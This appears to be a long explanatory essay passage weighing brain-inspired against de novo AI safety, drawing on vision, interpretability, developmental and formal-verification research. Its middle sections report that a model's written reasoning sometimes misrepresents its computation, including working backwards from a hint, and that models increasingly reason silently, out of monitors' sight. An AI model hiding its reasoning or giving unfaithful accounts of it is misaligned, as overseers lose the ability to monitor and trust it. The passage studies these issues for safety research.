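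Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that likeness to people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They found that its effect shrank when they moved from everyday objects to pictures of clothing, and shrank further with handwritten digits. They also point out that human ways of seeing a problem may not help at all with tasks like protein folding, which people do badly. An AGI would be doing a lot of work of that kind. (The dip in the middle recalls Eth's view that partly brain-like AI is the least safe sort, but it concerns accuracy on pictures and does not confirm him.)

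### Networks modelled on the visual cortex

Researchers can also copy the brain's visual system directly to make a network harder to fool. Vision networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are pictures that an attacker has changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network confidently mislabels them, for example by calling a dog a lorry.

In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layers of several convolutional networks with a fixed simulation of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The simulation included filters that respond to edges at particular angles, as V1 cells do, and some of the random noise in those cells' activity. The modified networks classified altered images more accurately than the original networks did. Later work includes *Matching the Neuronal Representations of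 V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), whose title states its conclusion, and *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), which adds a model of the processing before signals reach the cortex.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) used brain recordings from people instead of a hand-built simulation. It trained networks to recognise objects while pushing one of their last layers to match activity in one of seven successive areas of the human ventral visual stream, the pathway that identifies what a person is looking at. The later the area a network was matched to, the harder it was to fool. Random or shuffled recordings brought no such improvement, which is good evidence that the benefit came from information in the brain data and not merely from disturbing the training.

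So making a network more like a brain can make it more robust. It would also be useful if making a network more robust made it more like a brain, because engineers already have an easier way to make networks robust. In adversarial training, they generate altered images that fool the network and add them to its training data with the correct labels. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* notes that this is not biologically plausible, since children don't learn to see that way. But if it still made networks more like brains, robustness could be a sign that a network sees as people do.

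The evidence is mixed. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with two visual areas in macaque monkeys, and found that the training had made the networks less like ordinary networks but no more like the monkeys. By contrast, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports brain-like coding in robust networks but not in standard ones. The two findings may be compatible, because the second concerns local coding, which is how responses change when a picture changes slightly. A network could match the brain in that respect and still organise the whole range of objects differently.

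Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, put the question to people. They took four of the best adversarially trained networks and paired them off in all six possible ways. For each pair they searched for pictures that would split the two, using an image generator and an algorithm that bred better candidates over many rounds. If the first network was supposed to see category A and the second category B, the search minimised

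−log *p*₁(A) − log *p*₂(B),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two networks gave to those categories. This quantity is small only when both networks are confident and they disagree. A picture might look like a golden retriever to one and a lion to the other.

The search produced 1,008 pictures, and 60 participants chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, while the networks predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

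The average agreement had to be 50% whatever participants chose, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with each participant. One network could still have matched people's choices consistently while the others did not, but none stood out. When Reznik and colleagues also took confidence into account, they found a weak resemblance to human choices in the two convolutional networks.

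The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. Their answers matched participants' answers 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A person who guessed such a network's answer from the picture would do better than chance, but would be wrong noticeably more often than when guessing another person's answer.

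*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) reports that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also mislead primates. A perfect copy of the visual cortex would therefore inherit some weaknesses, though its users would tend to share them.

One project has extended the idea from pictures to conversation. Vision-language models answer questions about images, and some will abandon a correct answer if the user pushes hard enough, a fault known as sycophancy. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) reports that likeness to the early visual cortex protects such models against this manipulation. Sycophancy is closer than mislabelled photographs to the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. The result is also puzzling, because nobody supposes that the first stages of human vision make people stand their ground in an argument. It needs repeating with controls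 as careful as the shuffled brain recordings before anyone builds on it.

### Teaching networks to judge as people do

The 491 networks in the Princeton comparison differed in many ways besides their likeness to people, so the comparison could not show that likeness caused anything. A much better test is to take existing networks and make them more human-like, as Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a project led from Google DeepMind that Nature published in 2025.

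The study started from a common fault in vision networks, which are good at telling similar things apart, such as two breeds of dog, but bad at capturing broad relationships. One network placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants and fruit, because of their similar texture, colour or background, and far from pictures of other animals.

The researchers worked with odd-one-out questions, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. They corrected the fault in three steps:

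1. They adjusted a large existing network until its odd-one-out choices, and its degree of doubt about them, matched an existing set of human answers. This "teacher" reached 61.7% accuracy. People disagree with each other enough that the best possible score was about 66.7%.
2. The teacher then answered the same sort of question about a great many ImageNet pictures, far more than anyone could pay people to judge.
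3. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for changing their weights too much.

To check the results, they collected new answers from 473 people. On broad distinctions, the original networks agreed with the majority of participants 36% to 57% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. After the new training, the networks agreed with the majority 66% to 69% of the time, more often than a single participant agreed with the majority of the others (62%).

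The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues timed the participants, assuming that people take longer over choices they are unsure of. On broad distinctions, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training and about 0.5 after it. Of the vision results, this one bears most directly on predictability, because someone who finds a picture confusing can now reasonably expect the network's uncertainty to be high too, which they had little reason to expect before the training.

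The retrained networks also did better than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons when given one labelled example of each category, and their accuracy on natural photographs that most networks misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) later compared nine of these networks with their originals. The retrained versions predicted human odd-one-out choices better (57.9% against 48.0%). They also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, slightly better (a correlation of 0.40 against 0.35), even though their retraining used only people's choices.

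The networks' construction had not changed. They still learned by backpropagation, and most were transformers, a design that language models also use and that was not copied from an animal. The experiment therefore supports human-likeness but not biomorphic design, and it suggests that developers of de novo systems can get some of the benefit with a modest amount of human data.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks ignore context, although the odd one out among three objects can depend on what someone wants them for. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses that problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that human judgement varies between individuals and cultures, and that it contains mistakes and contradictions that might be better left out of a machine.

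None of this work asked people to predict what a network would do. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) came closer by testing whether people could understand the features inside six vision transformers. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to something in particular, such as a traffic light or a turtle's shell. Some participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected it to respond. Others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

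On a test of how well people understood a network's features, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, they scored 86 for a network trained only to name objects. They scored between 71 and 80 for four newer, more general networks of about the same size. The networks' similarity to people partly explained the gap, but their ability at practical tasks did not. Features were easier to understand in networks that grouped things into the same broad categories as people, while similarity in fine perceptual detail made no difference. With only six networks to compare, this pattern is suggestive at best.

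More worryingly, participants felt surest about the features of DINOv2, even though that was the network for which they clicked in the right place least accurately and their descriptions agreed least. Their sense of understanding a network was a poor guide to whether they did understand it. This is relevant to the concern raised in the case for familiarity, that a partial likeness would make people overconfident about biomorphic AI.

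### The NeuroAI roadmap

Much of this research fits a programme that Patrick Mineault and colleagues set out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (November 2024). Besides the imitation of animal bodies mentioned earlier, they propose copying the brain's sensory representations to make AI harder to fool, training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, working out which reward functions the brain uses, and using neuroscientists' methods to study artificial networks. They want a national laboratory, a research non-profit or an ambitious start-up to coordinate the tools and data. They argue that the money would not be wasted even if the safety benefits never came, because the same tools would speed up neuroscience. They acknowledge that many of the approaches remain speculative.

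Researchers have since made progress on the sensory part of the plan. The networks trained on recordings from seven visual areas tested it directly, with fair success. But vision is the easiest place to start, because neuroscientists know a great deal about it and any laboratory can count a network's mistakes. None of the vision experiments tested drives or goals, which the argument for biomorphic AGI depends on.

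*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a more recent overview, adds some risks that come with success. A system that models emotion or social understanding could use that ability to manipulate people. Regulators would also struggle to certify a system that keeps learning after release, because it would no longer be the system they tested.

### Human explanations of unhuman workings

Language models resemble people most closely in how they talk, so it is natural to ask them how they work. In 2025 Anthropic checked one model's answer against the computation it had actually performed.

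In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the network from 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than single artificial neurons, and diagrammed which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed or swapped features in the real model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the diagram.

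One of the problems they gave it was 36 + 59. The model did not write out any working, and its answer came from two paths that ran at the same time:

- **The rough path.** Some features registered only that one number was near 36 and the other near 60. These led to a feature for sums somewhere near 92.
- **The exact path.** Other features registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. These led to something like an entry in a memorised table, according to which such a sum ends in 5.

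The model then combined the two. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced this longer exchange as well and found the same features and the same two paths as before, so the model's explanation was a correct way to add 36 and 59 but not the method it had used.

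*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account, suggests a reason. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without a guide, because text does not show what goes on in a person's head. The two skills developed separately, and nothing in training required them to match.

The table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in some unexpected contexts, such as when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of the volume, 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model gave 1998. Few people would date a journal article this way, and a reader couldn't tell from the finished reference that the model had.

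This evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes that each cover only a small part of what the model does. The swapping experiments matter because the substitute network is an imperfect copy. Anthropic also says that a person needs several hours to analyse even a prompt of a few dozen words.

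The system's method partly resembles human mental arithmetic. Plenty of adults would round 59 up to 60 in their heads, and most have memorised that 6 and 9 make 15. People also give wrong accounts of how they do things. But the study undermines the inference from a human-sounding explanation to a human process, and a biomorphic AI would not necessarily restore it. A pupil who is taught to carry the 1 learns the procedure and its description together, so the two tend to match. A machine that learned as animals do would instead acquire many of its skills through practice, as a cyclist learns to balance, and cyclists usually cannot explain how they do it.

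Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. The stakes are higher in these cases because developers rely on reading the chain of thought, often with the help of a second model, to catch bad behaviour. The written steps don't always match what the model computes. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the intermediate steps it wrote corresponded to activity inside the network. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led to that answer.

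Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

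Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the more accurately a model predicts text after pretraining, the better it reasons without writing its steps down. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though they describe their measures as imperfect.

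Language models seemed easier to understand than animals in only one respect, which was that people could read their reasoning. Animals cannot describe their thoughts at all. If that advantage is shrinking, de novo AI is harder to understand than it seemed, but this doesn't make biomorphic AI any easier to understand, because a brain-like AGI would do most of its thinking silently from the beginning.

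### Watching a network develop

Researchers can also study how a network develops during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the usual study of finished models to the anatomy of adult organisms, and the study of training to embryology. Developers regularly save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can see when an ability appeared and what came before it.

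Ordinary language models develop in stages, as children do, so biomorphic designs may not have an advantage here even though people know a lot about child development. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues followed small transformers through training and found that they developed in distinct steps. A language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer fixed phrases, and later how to continue a repeated sequence the way it had continued earlier in the text.

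Their work draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory considers a learner that weighs up all possible settings of a network in the light of *n* examples. Each region of similar settings has a cost of roughly

*F* = *nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *L* is the average error in that region and *λ*, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. The learner favours the region with the lowest cost. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 5, while a better one has an error of 0.09 and a complexity of 20. With few examples, the simple solution costs less. After about 14,000 examples (using natural logarithms), the better one does, and the learner switches from one to the other. A gradual increase in data can thus produce a sudden change in what a network has learned.

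Real networks learn somewhat differently, because gradient descent adjusts one set of weights step by step and never compares all the possibilities. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for idealised learners in small models, but describes as conjectural the theory's connection with the stages that Hoogland and colleagues observed. Their observation of the stages does not depend on the theory being right.

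*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) takes the biological comparison further by treating short stretches of text as cells. For each stretch, the researchers measured how strongly the model's prediction depended on each part of the model, much as a biologist might measure which genes are active in a cell. They plotted the results on a flat map, with similar stretches close together, and watched the map change during training. It showed the formation of a known mechanism that continues repeated sequences. It also revealed a previously unnoticed structure that deals with runs of spaces. The same general layout appeared in all four training runs, though each started from different random weights.

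Because of that regularity, knowing how one model developed can help predict how the next will. But the model had only 3 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), while large language models have many billions.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (November 2026) explains some stages more completely, by using a language whose rules the researchers wrote themselves. Each sentence comes from a hidden tree, in which each symbol branches into two or three others until the words appear at the bottom. Small transformers in the style of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had to predict the last word. Their error fell in clear steps. At first they relied on the two words just before it. Each later step brought in a deeper level of the tree, and the researchers found that a representation of the corresponding hidden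 symbols emerged in the networks' internal activity at the same stage. Watching the system develop helped explain what it was doing, largely because the researchers knew in advance what structure there was to find, which nobody knows for English or for human values.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the theory to models of more realistic size, much larger than those Hoogland and colleagues used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that the local learning coefficient can distinguish two models that make the same number of errors but have reached different solutions. Ordinary tests would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal if one of the solutions fails in new circumstances. The survey still presents the field's main questions, such as which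 stages come before a given mechanism forms, as ones researchers hope to answer.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is optimistic about studying how networks learn, but it says that training large models "remains more alchemy than science", a comparison Yudkowsky made earlier.

So far, the study of development favours de novo systems, if it favours either kind. Researchers can save a language model at any point in its training, return to that point, change one thing and run the rest again. They could save copies of a biomorphic AI too, but if it learned by acting in the world and dealing with people, they could not easily repeat its experiences.

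## Why has brain-inspired AI been ranked the least safe design?

De novo AI has a modest advantage because engineers can save a system, change one thing and run its training again. Ten years ago, some safety researchers expected a much bigger advantage. They hoped that engineers who designed an AGI from first principles would understand it well enough to prove theorems about its behavior. Bostrom relied on this hope when he ranked designs in *Superintelligence* (2014), placing neuromorphic AI last, behind both de novo AI and whole brain emulation.

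### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's ranking comes from asking which of two reasons for trusting a very powerful machine could apply to each design. The first is that people understand the machine so well that they know what it will do before they switch it on. The second is that it already has good values, so they could trust it as they trust a decent person whose brain they have never examined.

| Design | Could its builders understand it well enough to give guarantees? | Would it come with human values? |
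|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | Perhaps, if the design is clean | No |
| Neuromorphic AI | Probably not | Probably not |
| Whole brain emulation | No | Yes, if the copy is accurate enough |

Eth summarises the argument and calls its logic "straightforward and sensible" before adding to it. Much of the argument depends on what makes a design clean or messy.

In a clean design, every part has an assigned job. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets its goal from the reward term in its formula, so a designer could change the goal by changing only that term. The brain evolved without any need to keep its parts separate in this way. The amygdala, for instance, takes part in fear, memory and learning about rewards. An engineer who copies it for one of these functions also gets the others, and one who leaves it out can't be sure what else will stop working. Eth therefore expects a messier system to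 be harder to align to "arbitrary values", meaning whatever values its builders choose.

Bostrom also considered how much the builders would need to know for each route. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, written for The Conversation in the same year as the book, he compares copying the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers. Copying lets a student pass without the understanding needed to work out the answers. Bostrom wanted the developers of the first AGI to know what they were doing, and ideally to prove theorems about how the system would behave as its intelligence grew.

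A few theorems of this kind exist for idealised agents, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes several. Nobody could derive anything so definite about a design that only partly copies the brain. In 2016, Martin and colleagues proved one such theorem about whether an AIXI-like agent would prefer to cease to exist. In AIXI's mathematics, an agent that no longer exists gets a reward of 0. Suppose its designers allow only rewards between −1 and 0, and it expects −0.2 at each of the next 100 steps. Surviving is then worth −20 and ceasing to exist is worth 0, so the agent prefers to cease to exist. If the designers add 1 to every reward, surviving is worth 80 and the preference reverses. Martin and colleagues thought that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, because an agent clever enough to find a way to destroy itself would do so.

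Another theorem is closer to Bostrom's wish for proofs that hold while a system improves itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent has no incentive to change its own goals if three conditions hold: it evaluates possible futures by its present goals, it can predict how changing itself would change its behaviour, and those goals do not themselves favour the change. But many practical learning systems fail at least one condition. A "model-free" agent, which learns which actions earn reward without learning how the world works, fails the first. Engineers can therefore rely on the theorem only if they build an agent that meets all three conditions.

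A design can also be well understood and still be unsafe. AIXI is about as clean as a design can be, but Bostrom writes in The Conversation that, as best anyone can tell, it would destroy the world if enough computing power existed to run it. The advantage of a clean design is that its builders can discover such a danger before they build it.

An emulation would be no easier to understand than the brain it came from, so the case for it depends on the values it inherits. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of chapter 14 of Bostrom's book, lists several of his doubts about relying on those values. People know a good deal about how humans behave but much less about how a modified emulation would. Humans are also often unkind, so human nature may be a poor template. *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds that even an accurate emulation might behave less morally than the original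 person, because it would have different abilities and live in different surroundings.

The most important of these doubts is about accuracy. An emulation might need to copy a brain more accurately to keep the person's values than to do the person's job. Bostrom thought engineers would probably produce a cruder emulation first, with a "distorted human-ish mind". A neuromorphic AI would resemble a human brain even less, since its designers would copy only what seemed useful for intelligence. They might well omit whatever makes people care about one another, and the parts they did copy could still be too complex to verify.

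Emulation still has supporters despite these doubts. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) presented it as a promising way to create "human-aligned software intelligence". Defenders of biomorphic AI dispute its place at the bottom of Bostrom's ranking because they think a partial copy could be good enough.

### The idea before *Superintelligence*

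Bostrom drew on several years of discussion between his colleagues in Oxford and the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky, who worked there, had described safe AI in 2008 as the "exact application of an exact art". Someone with that standard will object to any machine whose makers copied parts they did not understand.

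People around the institute nevertheless favoured emulation at first. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon gave three ways it might help. Psychologists' knowledge of people would apply to emulations, making it easier to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions for them. Fast emulations, running in many copies, could monitor later, less human machines. They could also do a great deal of theoretical research for a given amount of computing power, so that the next generation of AI would depend more on understanding and less on brute force.

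A workshop held after the 2011 summit reached a more cautious conclusion. According to passages quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion, the workshop's report advised against accelerating emulation technology because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The report also expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation. Brain-inspired AI thus entered the argument largely as an unwanted by-product of work on emulation, a technology many of the same people had hoped for.

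Those who ranked brain-inspired AI as the least safe design did not consider de novo AI safe either. When a commenter asked whether the argument about time also counted against speeding up de novo AI, the reply was that it did. The workshop's participants gave humanity a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, and the commenter who quoted this figure was much more pessimistic. If the participants were right, replacing de novo AI with even the worst imaginable design would reduce the chance of a good outcome by at most about 14 percentage points. Brain-inspired AI could therefore be the least safe design and still be only slightly more dangerous than de novo AI.

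### Eth's J-shaped curve

In 2017 Eth turned the ranking into a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. The graph combines a falling line for messiness, because more brain-like systems are harder to align to values that their builders choose, with a rising curve for the human values that an AGI contains if it is especially similar to a brain. The result is a J-shaped curve that falls from de novo AI to its lowest point at neuromorphic AI, then rises to emulation, which ends up higher than de novo AI.

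An invented formula shows what the shape depends on. Neither the formula nor its numbers are Eth's, and they illustrate the argument without measuring anything. Let *s* be the resemblance to a human brain, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect copy, and let

safety = (0.6 − 0.5*s*) + 0.9*s*⁸.

The bracket is the falling line, and the last term is the contribution of human values. The power of 8 keeps that contribution tiny until *s* is large; at *s* = 0.5 it adds less than 0.004. Safety is 0.60 at *s* = 0, falls to about 0.30 at *s* = 0.68, then rises to 1.00 at *s* = 1. A copy has to reach about *s* = 0.92 to be as safe as a machine with no resemblance.

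Changing the power changes how early human values arrive as the resemblance grows. The table gives the safety score for three choices.

| Resemblance *s* | Values arrive late (*s*⁸) | Values arrive earlier (*s*²) | Values grow in proportion (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

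If human values grow in proportion to resemblance, safety rises throughout and the J-shaped curve disappears. If they grow with the square of resemblance, a shallow dip remains, and any copy beyond *s* = 0.56 is safer than de novo AI. Someone can therefore accept that brains are messy and that perfect copies would have human values, but still reject the ranking because they expect those values to appear at a lower degree of resemblance.

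Bostrom's doubt about accuracy makes the late-arriving case more worrying. Suppose a copy becomes able to do most paid work at *s* = 0.7, almost exactly where the first version of the curve is lowest. A company that sells the copy's labour would have little commercial reason to spend another ten years reaching 0.95. This can happen without anyone wanting an unsafe design, as long as the copy becomes competent before it acquires values and development stops when the product works.

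Eth argues that minor mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable, because the brain withstands small disturbances. On the invented curve, however, an error that reduces *s* from 1 to 0.95 cuts safety from 1.00 to 0.72. If Eth is right, the curve should level off near *s* = 1, and an emulation would not have to be perfect to be safe.

Whether he is right probably depends on what the copy gets wrong. A person can lose many scattered brain cells without becoming noticeably less kind. But the hypothalamus, which takes up well under 1% of the brain, helps to control hunger, fear, sex and parental care. A copy without it would be more than 99% complete by volume, yet might have hardly any of the drives that people recognise. A graph with one horizontal axis cannot show this difference, which is a serious weakness. Two machines could resemble a brain equally overall, one with the cortex and no human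 drives, the other with carefully copied drives and an unbiological learning method. On Eth's curve, they would be equally safe. Advocates of biomorphic AI would choose the second, but they need to show that engineers can find and copy the right parts, rather than simply copy more of the brain.

### How clean is de novo AI?

The left-hand side of the curve depends on de novo AI being clean. That was at least a reasonable hope in 2014, although machine learning was already advancing quickly. Today's leading systems are not clean designs, because training, not engineers, sets their weights. Claude's developers had to discover after training that the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes.

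In The Conversation, Bostrom separates the mathematical approach from what he calls brute force, in which huge amounts of hardware partly replace insight. His example is the genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection. He considers both brute force and neuromorphic AI undesirable because they could succeed without their builders fully understanding the result. Training a language model is a more efficient kind of search than a genetic algorithm, but it fits his description of brute force well. By his reasoning, the de novo systems in use belong near neuromorphic AI in a safety ranking, and his praise for mathematical design does not apply to them.

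The invented formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that de novo AI is as messy as a brain. Messiness then no longer increases with resemblance, and the falling line becomes flat. At the height the line previously reached for a perfect copy, this gives

safety = 0.1 + 0.9*s*⁸.

Safety is now 0.10 for de novo AI, 0.15 for the partial copy at *s* = 0.7, and 1.00 for a perfect emulation. Human values still arrive late, but the partial copy is no longer the least safe design. It is slightly safer than de novo AI, though both are very unsafe.

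A brain-like design might also be tidier than Bostrom supposed. If Byrnes is right that the cortex is roughly one learning algorithm repeated many times, and that a small separate system supplies its rewards, then engineers could describe both fairly briefly. Most of the mess would be in what the machine had learned, as in a language model. But if the cortex depends on many specialised mechanisms that evolution added one by one, engineers would have to copy them with all their side effects, and the messiness argument would be as strong as it was in 2014.

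The table's other entry for de novo AI, that it comes without human values, has also become less certain. Eth thought it would be a "Herculean task" to specify values such as fairness or happiness in terms a de novo machine could understand. Language models do not resemble brains, yet they have learned a great deal about both values from human writing and can discuss a hard case of fairness sensibly. It is much less clear that they will act on this knowledge when it conflicts with what their training rewarded. Still, a system with some grasp of human values is a better starting point than the optimiser with no such knowledge that Eth and Bostrom had in mind.

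In *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk makes a different objection to the clean ideal. He thinks that people who imagine AGI as a machine optimising a formula are bound to conclude that it will be misaligned, because no formula for reward could capture human interests. If he is right, clean designs have a drawback, because keeping the goal in one place requires a goal simple enough to specify there. Jilk concludes that AGI should be neuromorphic throughout, but his premise supports only the weaker claim that its values must come from something richer than a formula, and human writing could also be that source.

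The ranking still holds only in a conditional form. A de novo AGI would be safer than a partial copy of a brain if its builders understood it well enough to give guarantees. Such a machine might still be possible, though no leading company is building one.

### Could anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Safety researchers are drawn to mathematical proof because testing cannot cover every situation. Self-Aware Systems' *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), from the website of AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argues that people should have a very convincing case for an advanced system's safety before they deploy it, and that a rigorously correct case is a mathematical proof. On this view, an AI that had learned human morality by reinforcement might be perfectly safe, but no one could be sure enough to switch it on responsibly. The same standard would rule out a neuromorphic AI raised by kind people,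 as well as every language model in use.

Verification, in this sense, means proving that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Neural networks can be verified when they are small. Take a network with one input *x* and the output

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

We can prove that *y* never exceeds 1 by considering which of the two ReLU units are active. If *x* is below 0, both are off and *y* = 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, only the first is on, and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is above 1, both are on, and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. These cases cover every input, including those that nobody will ever test.

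Neural networks are hard to verify because the number of cases can double with each unit. In 2017, a method called Reluplex verified properties of networks with 300 ReLU units, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes as a breakthrough. Such a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and Reluplex avoids checking most of them separately. Later tools can handle larger networks, but they typically prove narrow properties, for example that changing a picture by less than a set amount will not alter its label.

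MIRI (2014) expected autonomy to make verification harder still. It quoted a 2010 US Air Force report, according to which engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but could get only fairly low levels of autonomy certified, because suitable verification methods were lacking. MIRI thought an AI that acts on its own in arbitrary domains would be particularly difficult to verify, and more so if algorithms became harder for people to inspect, as they since have. Companies now release autonomous AI agents without anything like the assurance discussed in the Air Force report.

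*AGI Safety Literature Review* reports that Jilk and his co-authors on the 2017 paper about neuromorphic AGI answered Bostrom by arguing that it will probably be hard to prove properties of any type of AGI. They conclude that this difficulty puts neuromorphic designs at little disadvantage. Elsewhere, Jilk goes further, arguing that attempts to validate an AGI are futile if people care about outcomes in the physical world, and that writers on AI safety should stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure".

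Part of Jilk's case is that a machine with good intentions can still do harm. Suppose a hospital's software is proven never to choose a dose above the safe limit for the weight entered. If a nurse types 80 kilograms instead of 8 for a child, the proof still holds, but the child receives ten times the right dose. An AGI with provably good intentions would constantly face such gaps between its information and the world. But Jilk's conclusion is too sweeping. His argument shows that de novo AI can't be trusted completely, but it doesn't show that de novo AI is no more trustworthy than a copied brain. A proof that rules out one way of killing patients is worth having even if others remain, and builders who can get such a proof for only one of two designs have a reason to prefer that design.

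In 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review* left open whether the mathematical work it surveyed would ever produce guarantees that deserved more confidence than people might place in an emulation or a neuromorphic AGI.

The most developed answer since then is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, Omohundro among them. They would require three things before trusting a system:

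- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

An automatic insulin pump shows how the parts fit together. Its world model would be a set of equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, with a range of values for how sensitive different patients are to insulin. The specification might say that blood sugar must never fall below a certain level. The verifier would have to prove that the pump's program meets this specification for every patient in the range. If the equations leave out exercise, the proof doesn't account for it, and a patient who goes for a long run may still collapse.

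The proof may also establish a probability instead of a certainty, and then the quality of the world model limits what it is worth. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall chance of harm could be as high as

0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01,

or about one in a hundred. A proof a thousand times stronger would make almost no difference, whereas a better model would make a great deal.

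In 2015 writing the proofs looked like a major obstacle. It is much less of one in 2026, because AI systems now routinely write proofs that another program can check line by line. The checker applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or a copied brain wrote the proof. A hospital could therefore ask an AI it did not understand to write both the pump's program and the proof, and rely on neither until the checker had passed them. The pump's program, which may be a few thousand lines long, has to be clean, but the AI that wrote it can be messy. This way of working therefore removes much of Bostrom's reason for preferring a de novo author to a neuromorphic one.

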